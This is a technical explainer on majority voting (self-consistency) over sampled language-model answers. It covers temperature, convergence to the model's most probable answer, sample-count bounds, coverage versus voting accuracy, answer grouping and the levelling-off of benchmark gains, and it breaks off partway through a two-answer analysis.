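# Majority voting and self-consistency: choosing among sampled answers by agreement alone

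## How a vote among sampled answers works

Self-consistency is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A user asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. The method suits questions with a short, definite answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It requires no further training and nobody to mark the responses, but generating forty responses takes roughly forty times as much computation as generating one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced and named the method, though most people now call it majority voting.

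### Where the different answers come from

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always produces the same response. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run may choose a different token early on and end with a different answer.

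A setting called temperature, T, controls how much room the draw leaves to chance. If token i has the score uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, and only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that sampling turns into greedy decoding as T approaches zero. A vote would then be pointless because every response would be the same.

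The responses also include reasoning that leads to the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solve many more word problems if the prompt includes a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out intermediate steps. In one problem they show, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they included written reasoning, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model produced one chain of reasoning and one answer for each question.

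Voting helps more when the model writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning can vary from sample to sample. When Wang and colleagues had a model write short equations instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy on one set of word problems from 5.0% to 6.5%. When the same model reasoned in sentences, voting raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%. They attributed the smaller gain to the equations being short, which leaves less opportunity for the responses to differ.

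### The procedure

A sample, from here on, means one complete response drawn at random from the model, with its reasoning and its final answer. The vote then takes four steps:

1. Draw n samples independently, with the same prompt and the same settings each time.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Count how many samples ended on each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest count, and break a tie by some rule fixed in advance, such as a random draw.

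In symbols, if the extracted answers are a₁, …, aₙ, the vote returns

â = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i ended on the answer a and 0 otherwise. An ordinary single response is the case n = 1, as *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) points out.

Step 2 requires a rule for extracting answers and a rule for matching them. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with the words "The answer is" and, on arithmetic problems, took the first number that followed. Equivalent answers such as 0.5 and 1/2 must then be counted together, or they will split the vote. Essays and other free-form text may contain no answer that can be counted. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a variant for such cases, Universal Self-Consistency, which asks a language model to choose the response most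 consistent with the others instead of counting votes.

Step 3 gives every sample one vote and discards the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer from slightly wrong facts counts as much as a flawless one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model correctly answered that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but cited inexact population figures in its reasoning.

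Although the method is usually called majority voting, it is a plurality vote. It returns the most frequent answer, even if that answer has half the votes or fewer.

### A running example

Suppose the correct answer to a word problem is 48. Under fixed settings, a model answers 48 in 40% of its samples and 36 in 25%, the latter because of one easy mistake. The remaining 35% are spread over other wrong answers, each below 5%. These probabilities are the model's answer distribution for the problem. Whoever runs the vote sees only the samples, not these probabilities.

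Ten samples might end like this: 48, 36, 51, 48, 12, 48, 36, 40, 36, 48.

| Final answer | Votes out of ten |
|---|---|
| 48 (correct) | 4 |
| 36 | 3 |
| 51 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 |

The vote returns 48, although six of the ten samples gave other answers. A rule requiring more than half the votes would have returned no answer.

With ten samples, 48 won by only one vote. If one of the samples that ended on 48 had ended on 36, the wrong answer would have won four to three. If the sample that ended on 51 had ended on 36, the two leaders would have tied at four each, and a random tie-break would have been right half the time. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), which takes plurality votes over eight presentations of the same question, scores ties this way, using the expected correctness of a uniform draw among the tied candidates. With more samples, such chance differences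 matter less, and the result settles on the most probable answer, here 48.

### What "without an external verifier" means

An external verifier is a source of information about correctness other than the samples. Applying other selection methods to the same ten samples is the simplest way to see what information a vote does not use.

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a second language model as the scorer. They assembled GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. For each training problem they generated 100 solutions and labelled each one by whether it reached the known answer. They then trained the scorer to predict those labels. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one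 with the highest score. The scorer did not have the answer to the new problem, so its information about correctness came from the known answers to thousands of training problems. Other scorers, usually called reward models, learn from human preferences between responses.

A test suite checks a candidate program by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

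| Method | What it examines | Source of information about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | The final answers, all together | None beyond the samples' agreement |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Each whole response, reasoning included | Labels or preferences used to train the scorer |
| Test suite | The behaviour of each program | Tests written for the task |
| Proof checker | Each formal proof | The rules of logic |

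The difference matters in practice for rare answers. In the running example, a scorer could return 51 if that one response got the highest rating. If 51 had been correct, a good scorer would have selected it, but a plurality vote never returns an answer with one vote when another has four.

External checks can be wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to repair, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. They also ran the tests from a collection of competitive programming problems on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least some of those solutions failed. Cobbe and colleagues' labels had the opposite fault of marking a solution as correct when flawed reasoning happened to reach the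 right number.

The terminology in this field is not settled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls self-consistency "a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution", and Xiao and Zhu list majority voting among simple heuristic verifiers. That usage is harmless as long as it is clear that the vote adds no information from outside the samples. The model's knowledge comes from its training, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments the prompt also contained a handful of problems with correct, hand-written solutions, but the vote does not check the particular answers sampled.

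Some methods combine voting with an external verifier, whose scores determine which solutions vote. Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a vote among the highest-scoring solutions than from taking the single top one. With 100 solutions, a vote among only the top three to five worked best; with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30 did.

### Coverage

All these methods can only choose among the answers the model has produced. Coverage, also called pass@n, is the fraction of problems on which at least one of n samples is correct. For a problem the model gets right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct sample is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example p is 0.4, so ten samples include the correct answer with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

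Researchers do not know p and have to estimate coverage from samples. Brown and colleagues use a standard formula for this. If N samples contain c correct ones, the estimated chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. The ten samples above contain four correct ones, so the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. The true figure is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Averaging over many problems evens out errors of this kind.

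Coverage is an upper limit on what selection can achieve, not a selection method, because computing it requires an answer key or a reliable checker. When a checker is available, selection can reach that limit. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues used test suites to identify successful repairs, which raised the share of bugs one model fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Without a checker, a correct answer may go unnoticed among the samples. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but a single correct answer among 100 will hardly ever win a vote. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats coverage and the ability to identify the right candidate as separate resources, and argues that reliable selection requires an additional signal such as execution, tests or proof checking.

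### The 2022 experiments

Agreement alone did surprisingly well when Wang and colleagues first tried it. They tested four language models: UL2, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); LaMDA, with 137 billion; two versions of GPT-3, with 175 billion; and PaLM, with 540 billion. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. They reused Wei and colleagues' prompts, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the vote with a single greedy response that used chain-of-thought reasoning.

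| Model | GSM8K, one greedy response | GSM8K, vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The best-known figure is PaLM's gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on such problems and paired with their scorer. PaLM's greedy responses already scored slightly above that, so the larger model was enough to beat the record, and voting widened the margin. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and in a few cases voting didn't help at all. For example, UL2 scored zero on the last-letter puzzle with or without a vote.

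Comparing a vote over 40 responses with a single response favors the vote, so comparisons that give the alternatives the same budget are more informative. Sample-and-rank draws the same number of samples but returns the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. On GPT-3, it improved on greedy decoding by much less than voting did. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at every step and returns the most probable complete one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports that beam search with UL2 fell from 23.6% with one beam to 10.2% with 40 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, while a vote over 40 samples scored 26.9%. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, beam search scored 10.5% with 40 beams and a vote over 40 samples scored 14.7%. These results are weak evidence by themselves because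 UL2 was a weak model and its AQuA scores are close to what guessing among five options would give.

Another test suggests that how the responses are generated matters more than the number of votes. Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, took one greedy response to each version and held a vote among them. This raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote among 40 sampled responses raised it to 27.7%.

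The method soon became routine. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model trained specifically to reason, gives results for a vote over 64 samples on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes voting as one of the most common ways to use extra computation for reasoning, but warns that it can lower accuracy on hard problems.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting works because correct lines of reasoning should reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. A hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes can lead to many different answers. In one of their examples, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy response left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. One sampled response subtracted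 both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, then subtracted 20, and also got 25. The hypothesis does not rule out a common mistake like the 36 in the running example, which a quarter of the samples share.

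## What the vote converges to: the model's most probable answer

With enough samples, a vote returns the most probable answer in the model's answer distribution, known as the mode. In the running example, the mode is 48, which is correct. If the model made the easy mistake often enough, the mode would be 36, and extra samples would make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

### Adding up the lines of reasoning

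The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many different responses can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer a is a sum:

p(a) = Σᵣ P(r, a),

where r runs over every line of reasoning that could lead to a. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* calls this marginalizing out the reasoning, the statistician's term for such a sum. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are far too many possible lines of reasoning, but sampling estimates it. Each sample ends on a with probability p(a). By the law of large numbers, the fraction of samples that end on a approaches p(a) as the number of samples grows. Once all the fractions are close enough to their probabilities, the mode has the most votes. The one exception is an exact tie for first place, where the winner continues to depend on chance.

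*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for answers of limited length, the majority vote converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. It also shows that accuracy across a whole benchmark approaches a fixed limit for the same reason.

The proof does not require the most probable answer to be correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a question has only two possible answers and the correct one has a probability ρ below one half, a vote among m samples returns the correct answer with probability at most exp(−2m(½ − ρ)²). With ρ = 0.4, a vote among 200 samples is right less than 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

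### Why a vote can beat greedy decoding

Suppose the word problem in the running example asks how many loaves a bakery sells from Monday through Thursday if it sells 12 a day. The easy mistake is to count three days instead of four. The probabilities of the invented responses below add up to those given earlier.

| Response | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday is 3 days after Monday, and 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 | 15% |
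| From Monday to Thursday is 3 days: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 36 | 10% |
| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday: 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 | 9% |
| 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48 | 48 | 9% |
| Two days make 24, and twice 24 is 48 | 48 | 8% |
| Five weekdays make 60, less Friday's 12 is 48 | 48 | 7% |
| 4 × 10 = 40, 4 × 2 = 8, and 40 + 8 = 48 | 48 | 7% |
| All other responses | Various | 35% in total |

The most probable single response ends in 36, but the most probable answer is 48, because five moderately likely responses lead to it and their probabilities add up to 40%. Greedy decoding would return 36 here. The listed responses all begin differently, so if no other response shares their first words, "Thursday" is the most probable opening and the first response follows from it. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and each has a tiny probability, but an answer's probability is still the sum of the probabilities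 of the responses that lead to it.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response either. Suppose 60% of responses begin with "First" and then continue in ten equally likely ways, while the other 40% are identical and begin with "Each". Greedy decoding starts with "First" and produces a response with a probability of 6%, missing the one with 40%. A better search would find the 40% response here, but it would still return 36 in the bakery problem. This is one reason sample-and-rank and beam search, which favor probable responses, gained less than voting in the 2022 experiments.

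Greedy decoding can also beat the vote. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through one standard argument with a probability of 30%, and makes four variants of a mistake, each with a probability of 10%, that all lead to the same wrong answer. The greedy response is then correct, but the vote converges to the wrong answer because its total probability is 40%. On mathematics, the evidence favors voting. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote among 50 samples on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

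| Benchmark | Greedy response | Vote among 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 66.6% | 92.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) | 38.0% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 65.2% | 65.3% |

On MATH-500, the greedy response and the vote must have given different answers on at least one problem in seven to account for the gap between their scores.

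### How many votes it takes

The speed of convergence depends mainly on the margin, the probability of the mode minus the probability of the runner-up. In the running example the margin, written γ, is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. A bound on the chance that n votes miss the mode takes three steps:

1. Compare the mode with a single rival. Score each sample +1 if it ends on the mode, −1 if it ends on the rival and 0 otherwise. The rival draws level or overtakes only if the scores add up to zero or less, although their expected average is at least γ.
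2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded scores is likely to fall below its expected value. For scores between −1 and 1, the chance of a total of zero or less is at most exp(−nγ²/2).
3. Add up the rivals. The vote can miss the mode only if at least one rival catches up, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound.

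With K possible answers, the result is

P(the vote misses the mode) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−nγ²/2).

Dufour and colleagues prove the bound in this form. *BARS* (2026) derives the same bound and replaces K, which is usually unknown, with an upper limit on the number of answers. Solving the bound for n shows that the chance of a miss is at most δ once n reaches (2/γ²) ln((K − 1)/δ).

Suppose the remaining 35% in the running example is split equally among eight wrong answers, so that 48 has nine rivals. The bound is then 9 exp(−0.01125n), which does not fall below 5% until 462 samples.

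A normal approximation gives a more realistic figure. The score that compares 48 with 36 has a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.6275. When n is large, the total over n samples is roughly normally distributed, so the chance that 36 gets more votes than 48 is about Φ(−0.15√n/√0.6275), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This ignores the eight rare answers, which hardly ever win after a few dozen votes.

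| Samples | Hoeffding and union bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Over 100% (no information) | 12% |
| 100 | Over 100% (no information) | 2.9% |
| 200 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 0.001% |

By the normal approximation, it takes 76 samples to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, about a sixth as many as the bound requires. Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the scores' limits of −1 and 1 and so must also hold for scores that vary more than these do. The union bound widens the gap by treating each rare answer as if it were as strong a rival as 36.

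A large number of possible answers can make the bound far worse. Unless the sampler excludes improbable tokens, every string has a nonzero probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, for which the formula would require about 5,000 samples. Grouping the rare answers avoids this. Since each has a probability below 5%, they fit into two groups, each with a total probability below 20%. If neither group gets as many votes as 48, no answer in either group can. The bound becomes exp(−0.01125n) + 2 exp(−0.02n), which falls below 5% at 281 samples no matter how many rare answers there are.

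In practice nobody knows the margin in advance, so it has to be estimated from the votes. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts the current leader as the mode, with about 95% confidence, if its lead in vote share is at least 1.16/√n. The calculation treats the counts of the two leading answers as independent, but a sample that ends on 48 cannot also end on 36, so the lead varies more than the formula assumes. For a lead of 0.15, the rule requires 60 samples, while the variance above gives 76. Rules that stop sampling early also depend on the leader not changing later, and *Best-of-∞* (2025) shows that beyond some number of samples the mode stays in the lead with high probability.

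### Voting compared with a perfect verifier

A vote needs many samples to separate two answers with similar probabilities. After n votes, the mode leads by about nγ on average, with random variation on the order of √n. The average lead exceeds this variation only when n is greater than roughly 1/γ², so halving the margin γ quadruples the number of samples needed.

Best-of-n with a perfect verifier needs far fewer samples than voting, because a single correct sample is enough. If the correct answer is the mode, its probability is at least γ, and the chance that n samples all miss it is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ, so on the order of 1/γ samples are enough. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves both results and shows that neither rate can be improved in general. The hard case for voting is a question with two answers, whose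 probabilities are (1 + γ)/2 and (1 − γ)/2. The hard case for best-of-n is a question whose correct answer has a probability only slightly above γ, with many wrong answers that are each even less likely.

The comparison assumes that samples are independent, that the correct answer is the mode, and that the scorer gives its highest score only to the correct answer. Huang and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that the model's answer probabilities would be such a scorer whenever the mode is correct. But nobody knows those probabilities, and a vote estimates them. The advantage of best-of-n comes from the scorer's extra information, and it isn't guaranteed when the scorer is a trained reward model that sometimes prefers a wrong answer.

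Their proof for voting also has a gap. They state that 2 ln(1/δ)/γ² samples are enough, regardless of the number of rival answers. The proof relies on a bound on the total difference between the vote shares and the probabilities, but that bound fails when there are many possible answers. If 70% of the probability is spread over a million answers, 67 samples will miss almost all of them, so the total difference is at least about 0.7, whereas the proof's bound is 0.3 with 95% probability. The 1/γ² rate still holds, because the union bound also gives it, with an additional logarithmic factor.

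The two rates understate the difference in many cases, because best-of-n depends on the probability of the correct answer and not on the margin. In the running example, six samples have a 95% chance of including a 48, whereas a vote needs about 76 samples to be equally reliable. If 36 had a probability of 39% instead of 25%, the vote would need about 21,000 samples, while best-of-n with a perfect verifier would still need six.

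### What counts as the same answer

All of this assumes we have already decided which responses agree. The answer distribution assigns a probability to each group of agreeing responses, so grouping them differently can change which answer is most probable.

Suppose the model writes the correct answer as "48" in 22% of samples and as "48.0" in 18%. A program that compares strings counts these as two different answers, so the mode becomes the wrong answer 36, with 25%. More samples make the vote more likely to choose 36, because the vote converges to the mode of the answers as the program groups them. If the program treats "48" and "48.0" as the same answer, their combined share is 40%, and 48 is the mode again.

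Merging too much can be just as harmful. Suppose ten samples contain four votes for 48, three for 36, two for 37 and one for 12. If the matching rule ignores differences of one, 36 and 37 form a group of five and beat 48. Such tolerances also don't define clear groups, because 36 matches 37 and 37 matches 38, but 36 does not match 38. The groups therefore depend on which answer the program starts with.

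For numbers, normalization solves most of the problem of recognizing equal answers that are written differently. A program removes units, currency signs and thousands separators, converts fractions and decimals to one format, and may use computer algebra to check whether two expressions are equal. Applying these rules requires no judgment from a model, but whoever writes them has to decide, for example, whether 0.33 is the same answer as 1/3.

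Voting on free-text answers requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Asked why ice floats, a model might answer that ice is less dense than water in 30% of samples, that water expands when it freezes in 25%, and that ice contains trapped air in 35%. Trapped air wins if the three are counted separately, but the first two describe the same cause and together have 55%. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) votes over such groups, which it calls semantic equivalence classes. It also shows that the largest group is the Bayesian estimate of the most probable one, provided that the prior treats all groups alike. This result assumes the answers have already been grouped, so it does not correct errors in the grouping.

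Universal self-consistency, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the grouping by putting all the responses into one prompt and having the model choose. It can therefore be used for summaries and long answers, but the choice is itself a model output, and it may depend on a response's style or position in the list. Because no votes are counted, the bounds above do not apply, and more samples do not guarantee convergence. All the responses must also fit in the prompt.

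Programs allow a more objective comparison, because a computer can run them and compare their outputs even when their code looks different. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming that DeepMind described in 2022, generated a very large number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. A separately trained model then produced additional inputs, for which nobody had the correct outputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all these inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten. This grouping measures only agreement, so programs with the same bug end up in the same group. The example tests, by contrast, come with correct outputs, which makes them an external verifier.

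### Graded agreement

In a plurality vote two answers either match or they don't. Two translations of a sentence may share most of their meaning without being equivalent, and a vote in which every translation is unique has no winner. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which is common in machine translation, replaces matching with a similarity score u. It returns the sample with the highest average similarity to all the samples:

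ŷ = arg max over y of (1/n) Σᵢ u(y, yᵢ).

If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, an answer's average is its vote share, and the method is an ordinary plurality vote. Other similarity scores can produce a different winner. For example, if similarity falls with the square of the difference between two numbers, the method returns the sample closest to the mean. The ten samples from the running example have a mean of 40.3, so the method returns 40, an incorrect answer that received only one vote. Choosing an answer near the mean may suit a temperature forecast, but it doesn't suit a problem that has one right answer.

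The similarity score also determines whether the method uses a second model. Counting shared words requires only a formula, but a trained measure of translation quality is itself a model, so the chosen answer also depends on what that model learned from its training data.

| Method | What decides whether responses agree | What it adds to the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Comparison of strings | Nothing |
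| Numeric normalization | Fixed rules | Conventions chosen by a person |
| Grouping by meaning | Usually a language model or trained similarity measure | A model's judgment |
| Universal self-consistency | A language model that reads all the responses | A model's judgment |
| Grouping programs by behavior | Outputs on test inputs | Results of execution |
| Minimum Bayes risk | A similarity score | A model's judgment if the score is a trained one |

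### How temperature and prompts move the mode

The answer distribution depends on the model's settings, so changing them can change the mode. Suppose that the first word of a response to the bakery problem determines the rest, that the probabilities in the table apply at temperature 1, and that the remaining 35% consists of eight equally likely responses. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.4, the most probable response grows from 15% to 36%. The answer 36 now has 49% and 48 has 38%, so the vote converges to 36, the greedy answer, and loses the benefit of adding up different lines of reasoning.

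Raising the temperature has the opposite effect up to a point, but eventually makes the text incoherent. Li and colleagues found that as the temperature rose on mathematics problems, individual samples became less accurate, but majority votes with enough samples to give a stable result became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, because high temperatures scatter the answers and make a small vote more likely to miss the model's most probable answer.

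They also tried adjusting the temperature during sampling, raising it when the leading answer was well ahead and lowering it when the vote was close. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on the MATH benchmark with 40 samples, this raised average accuracy across ten starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method mainly compensates for a poor starting temperature. A vote that mixes temperatures estimates a blend of several answer distributions rather than a single one.

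A temperature near 1 is not a safe default for every model. Dufour and colleagues found that majority voting with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown was most accurate at a temperature of 0.12, with 34.3% correct. Choosing the best temperature for each task, instead of their fixed 0.7, would have raised accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points for the stronger OLMo model but by as much as 16.9 points for weaker models.

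They also give an example in which the token probabilities stay the same and only the source of randomness changes. A model chooses between A and B twice, and the correct sequence is AB. It gives A a 60% probability the first time and B a 60% probability the second. In ordinary sampling the two choices are independent, so AB is the most common sequence at 36%, ahead of AA and BB at 24% each. In the other method, each response draws one random bonus for A and one for B, adds the same bonuses to the token scores at both steps, and takes the highest-scoring token each time. A large bonus for A then produces AA, and a large bonus for B produces BB. These sequences now have 40% each and AB only 20%, so the vote converges to a wrong answer.

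Prompts influence the distribution as well. In one of the 2022 experiments, the researchers replaced all the numbers in the prompt's worked examples, except the final answers, with random ones. LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, and its accuracy with 40 votes fell from 27.7% to 23.4%. Voting still improved accuracy, but the sampled answers came from a worse distribution.

If each sample uses a different prompt, the vote converges to the mode of the answer distribution averaged across the prompts. Averaging may give the correct answer some probability on more problems without making it the most probable answer. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had several models suggest ideas for solving each problem and added a different idea to the prompt for each attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, this raised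 GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MATH from 73% to 79%, but it did not consistently improve results when a vote chose the answer. Raising the correct answer's probability above zero is enough for a perfect verifier to find it eventually, but it helps a vote in the long run only if the correct answer becomes the mode.

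## Why the gains from more votes level off

Researchers usually judge voting by its score on a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers. As the number of votes grows, the score tends to rise quickly, then slowly, then hardly at all. It levels off because the vote settles on the model's most likely answer to each problem, which is correct for some problems and wrong for others.

### The limit for a whole benchmark

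Let Aᵢ(n) be the probability that a vote among n samples returns the correct answer to problem i. On a benchmark of M problems, the expected accuracy is the average

A(n) = (1/M) Σᵢ Aᵢ(n).

Because each vote converges to the mode, Aᵢ(n) approaches 1 if the mode is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving aside exact ties, the average over problems therefore approaches the fraction whose mode is correct, called the modal hit rate. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this limit the same way in *When More Sampling Hurts* and stress that it does not depend on the number of samples. Only a different model, prompt or sampling setting can raise it.

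An invented benchmark has five problems. Problem B has the probabilities of the running example, and in problem C the probabilities of the two leading answers are swapped.

| Problem | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the leading wrong answer | Vote with very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | Right |
| B | 40% | 25% | Right |
| C | 25% | 40% | Wrong |
| D | 2% | 60% | Wrong |
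| E | 0% | 50% | Wrong |

A single sample is right 27.4% of the time on average, while the vote approaches 40%. This net improvement combines accuracy gains of 30 percentage points on A and 60 on B with losses of 25 points on C and 2 on D.

Coverage has a higher limit. It approaches 80% here because E is the only problem the model never solves. Coverage never falls as samples are added, but it can approach its limit slowly. Ten samples give 62% and a hundred give 77%. If the model had the same 27.4% success rate on every problem, ten samples would already give 96%. Bay and Yearick prove that, for the same average success rate, coverage is always lower when problems differ in difficulty than when they are equally hard.

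Coverage curves often climb slowly over thousands of samples because many problems have success rates close to zero. Suppose the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The fraction of problems still unsolved after n samples then shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is small if many success rates are close to zero. With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved fraction requires four times as many total samples. If every problem had a 27% success rate, two or three more samples would halve it each time.

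### How large the gap is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured voting accuracy and coverage on responses that Beeching, Tunstall and Rush released in 2024. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Majority voting reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and changed little after that, while coverage rose to 88%. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but voting selected a different one. Bay and Yearick call this difference between coverage and voting accuracy the identifiability gap.

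The correct answer can win without a majority of the votes, as in the running example, where it wins with only 40%. A common shortcut for predicting the limit of voting misses such problems, because it counts only those on which more than half of the samples are correct. On these responses the shortcut gives 20%, which is far too low, since more than half of the voting accuracy on MATH-500 came from the problems it misses. It is exact only if there are just two possible answers, because every wrong sample then votes for the same answer.

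Bay and Yearick measure how scattered the answers are with an effective number of answers, 1/Σₐ p(a)². It equals k if k answers are equally likely, and it is smaller if some are likelier than others. In the running example it is about 4.2, although the model gives ten different answers. On MATH-500, the median was about 13. Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs roughly this many samples, or a small multiple of that, but this is only a rough guide. A question with two answers at 51% and 49% has an effective number of about two, but its margin is so narrow that, by the normal approximation, finding the mode with 95% reliability takes almost 7,000 votes. A benchmark score can still level off after a few dozen votes if few of its problems have margins that narrow.

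Researchers noticed the leveling off soon after they began using self-consistency. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, a group of Google's PaLM models trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Voting reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, but coverage kept improving. Their explanation was that a vote only has to identify the most common answer, while coverage also increases when a correct answer appears only rarely.

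For the Minerva model with 62 billion parameters, a vote over 256 samples solved 43.4% of MATH, while coverage was 84.5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected cases where the vote failed and only one sample had the correct answer, and estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached it through faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that coverage was above 68%. That is still well above the vote's accuracy, but coverage based on final answers alone overstates how many problems a model can solve.

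In 2024 Brown and colleagues reported that voting accuracy leveled off beyond several hundred samples. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the responses that Brown's group had released, which included up to 10,000 samples per problem. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 77% of single samples and 87% of votes, and its coverage was practically 100%. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the figures were 93%, 97% and practically 100%. The gap between voting accuracy and coverage was therefore much narrower for the stronger model on these easy problems than for the small model on MATH-500.

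### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Adding votes can raise accuracy and then lower it before it levels off. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues observed this rise and fall in 2024 when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice physics questions, and they attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) works out the complete theory for questions with two possible answers.

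Take a question that the model answers correctly with probability q, and compare a vote among 2k + 1 samples with a vote among 2k + 3. The two additional samples can change the result in only two situations:

1. The correct answer had k votes, one short of a majority, and both new samples are correct. The vote changes from wrong to right.
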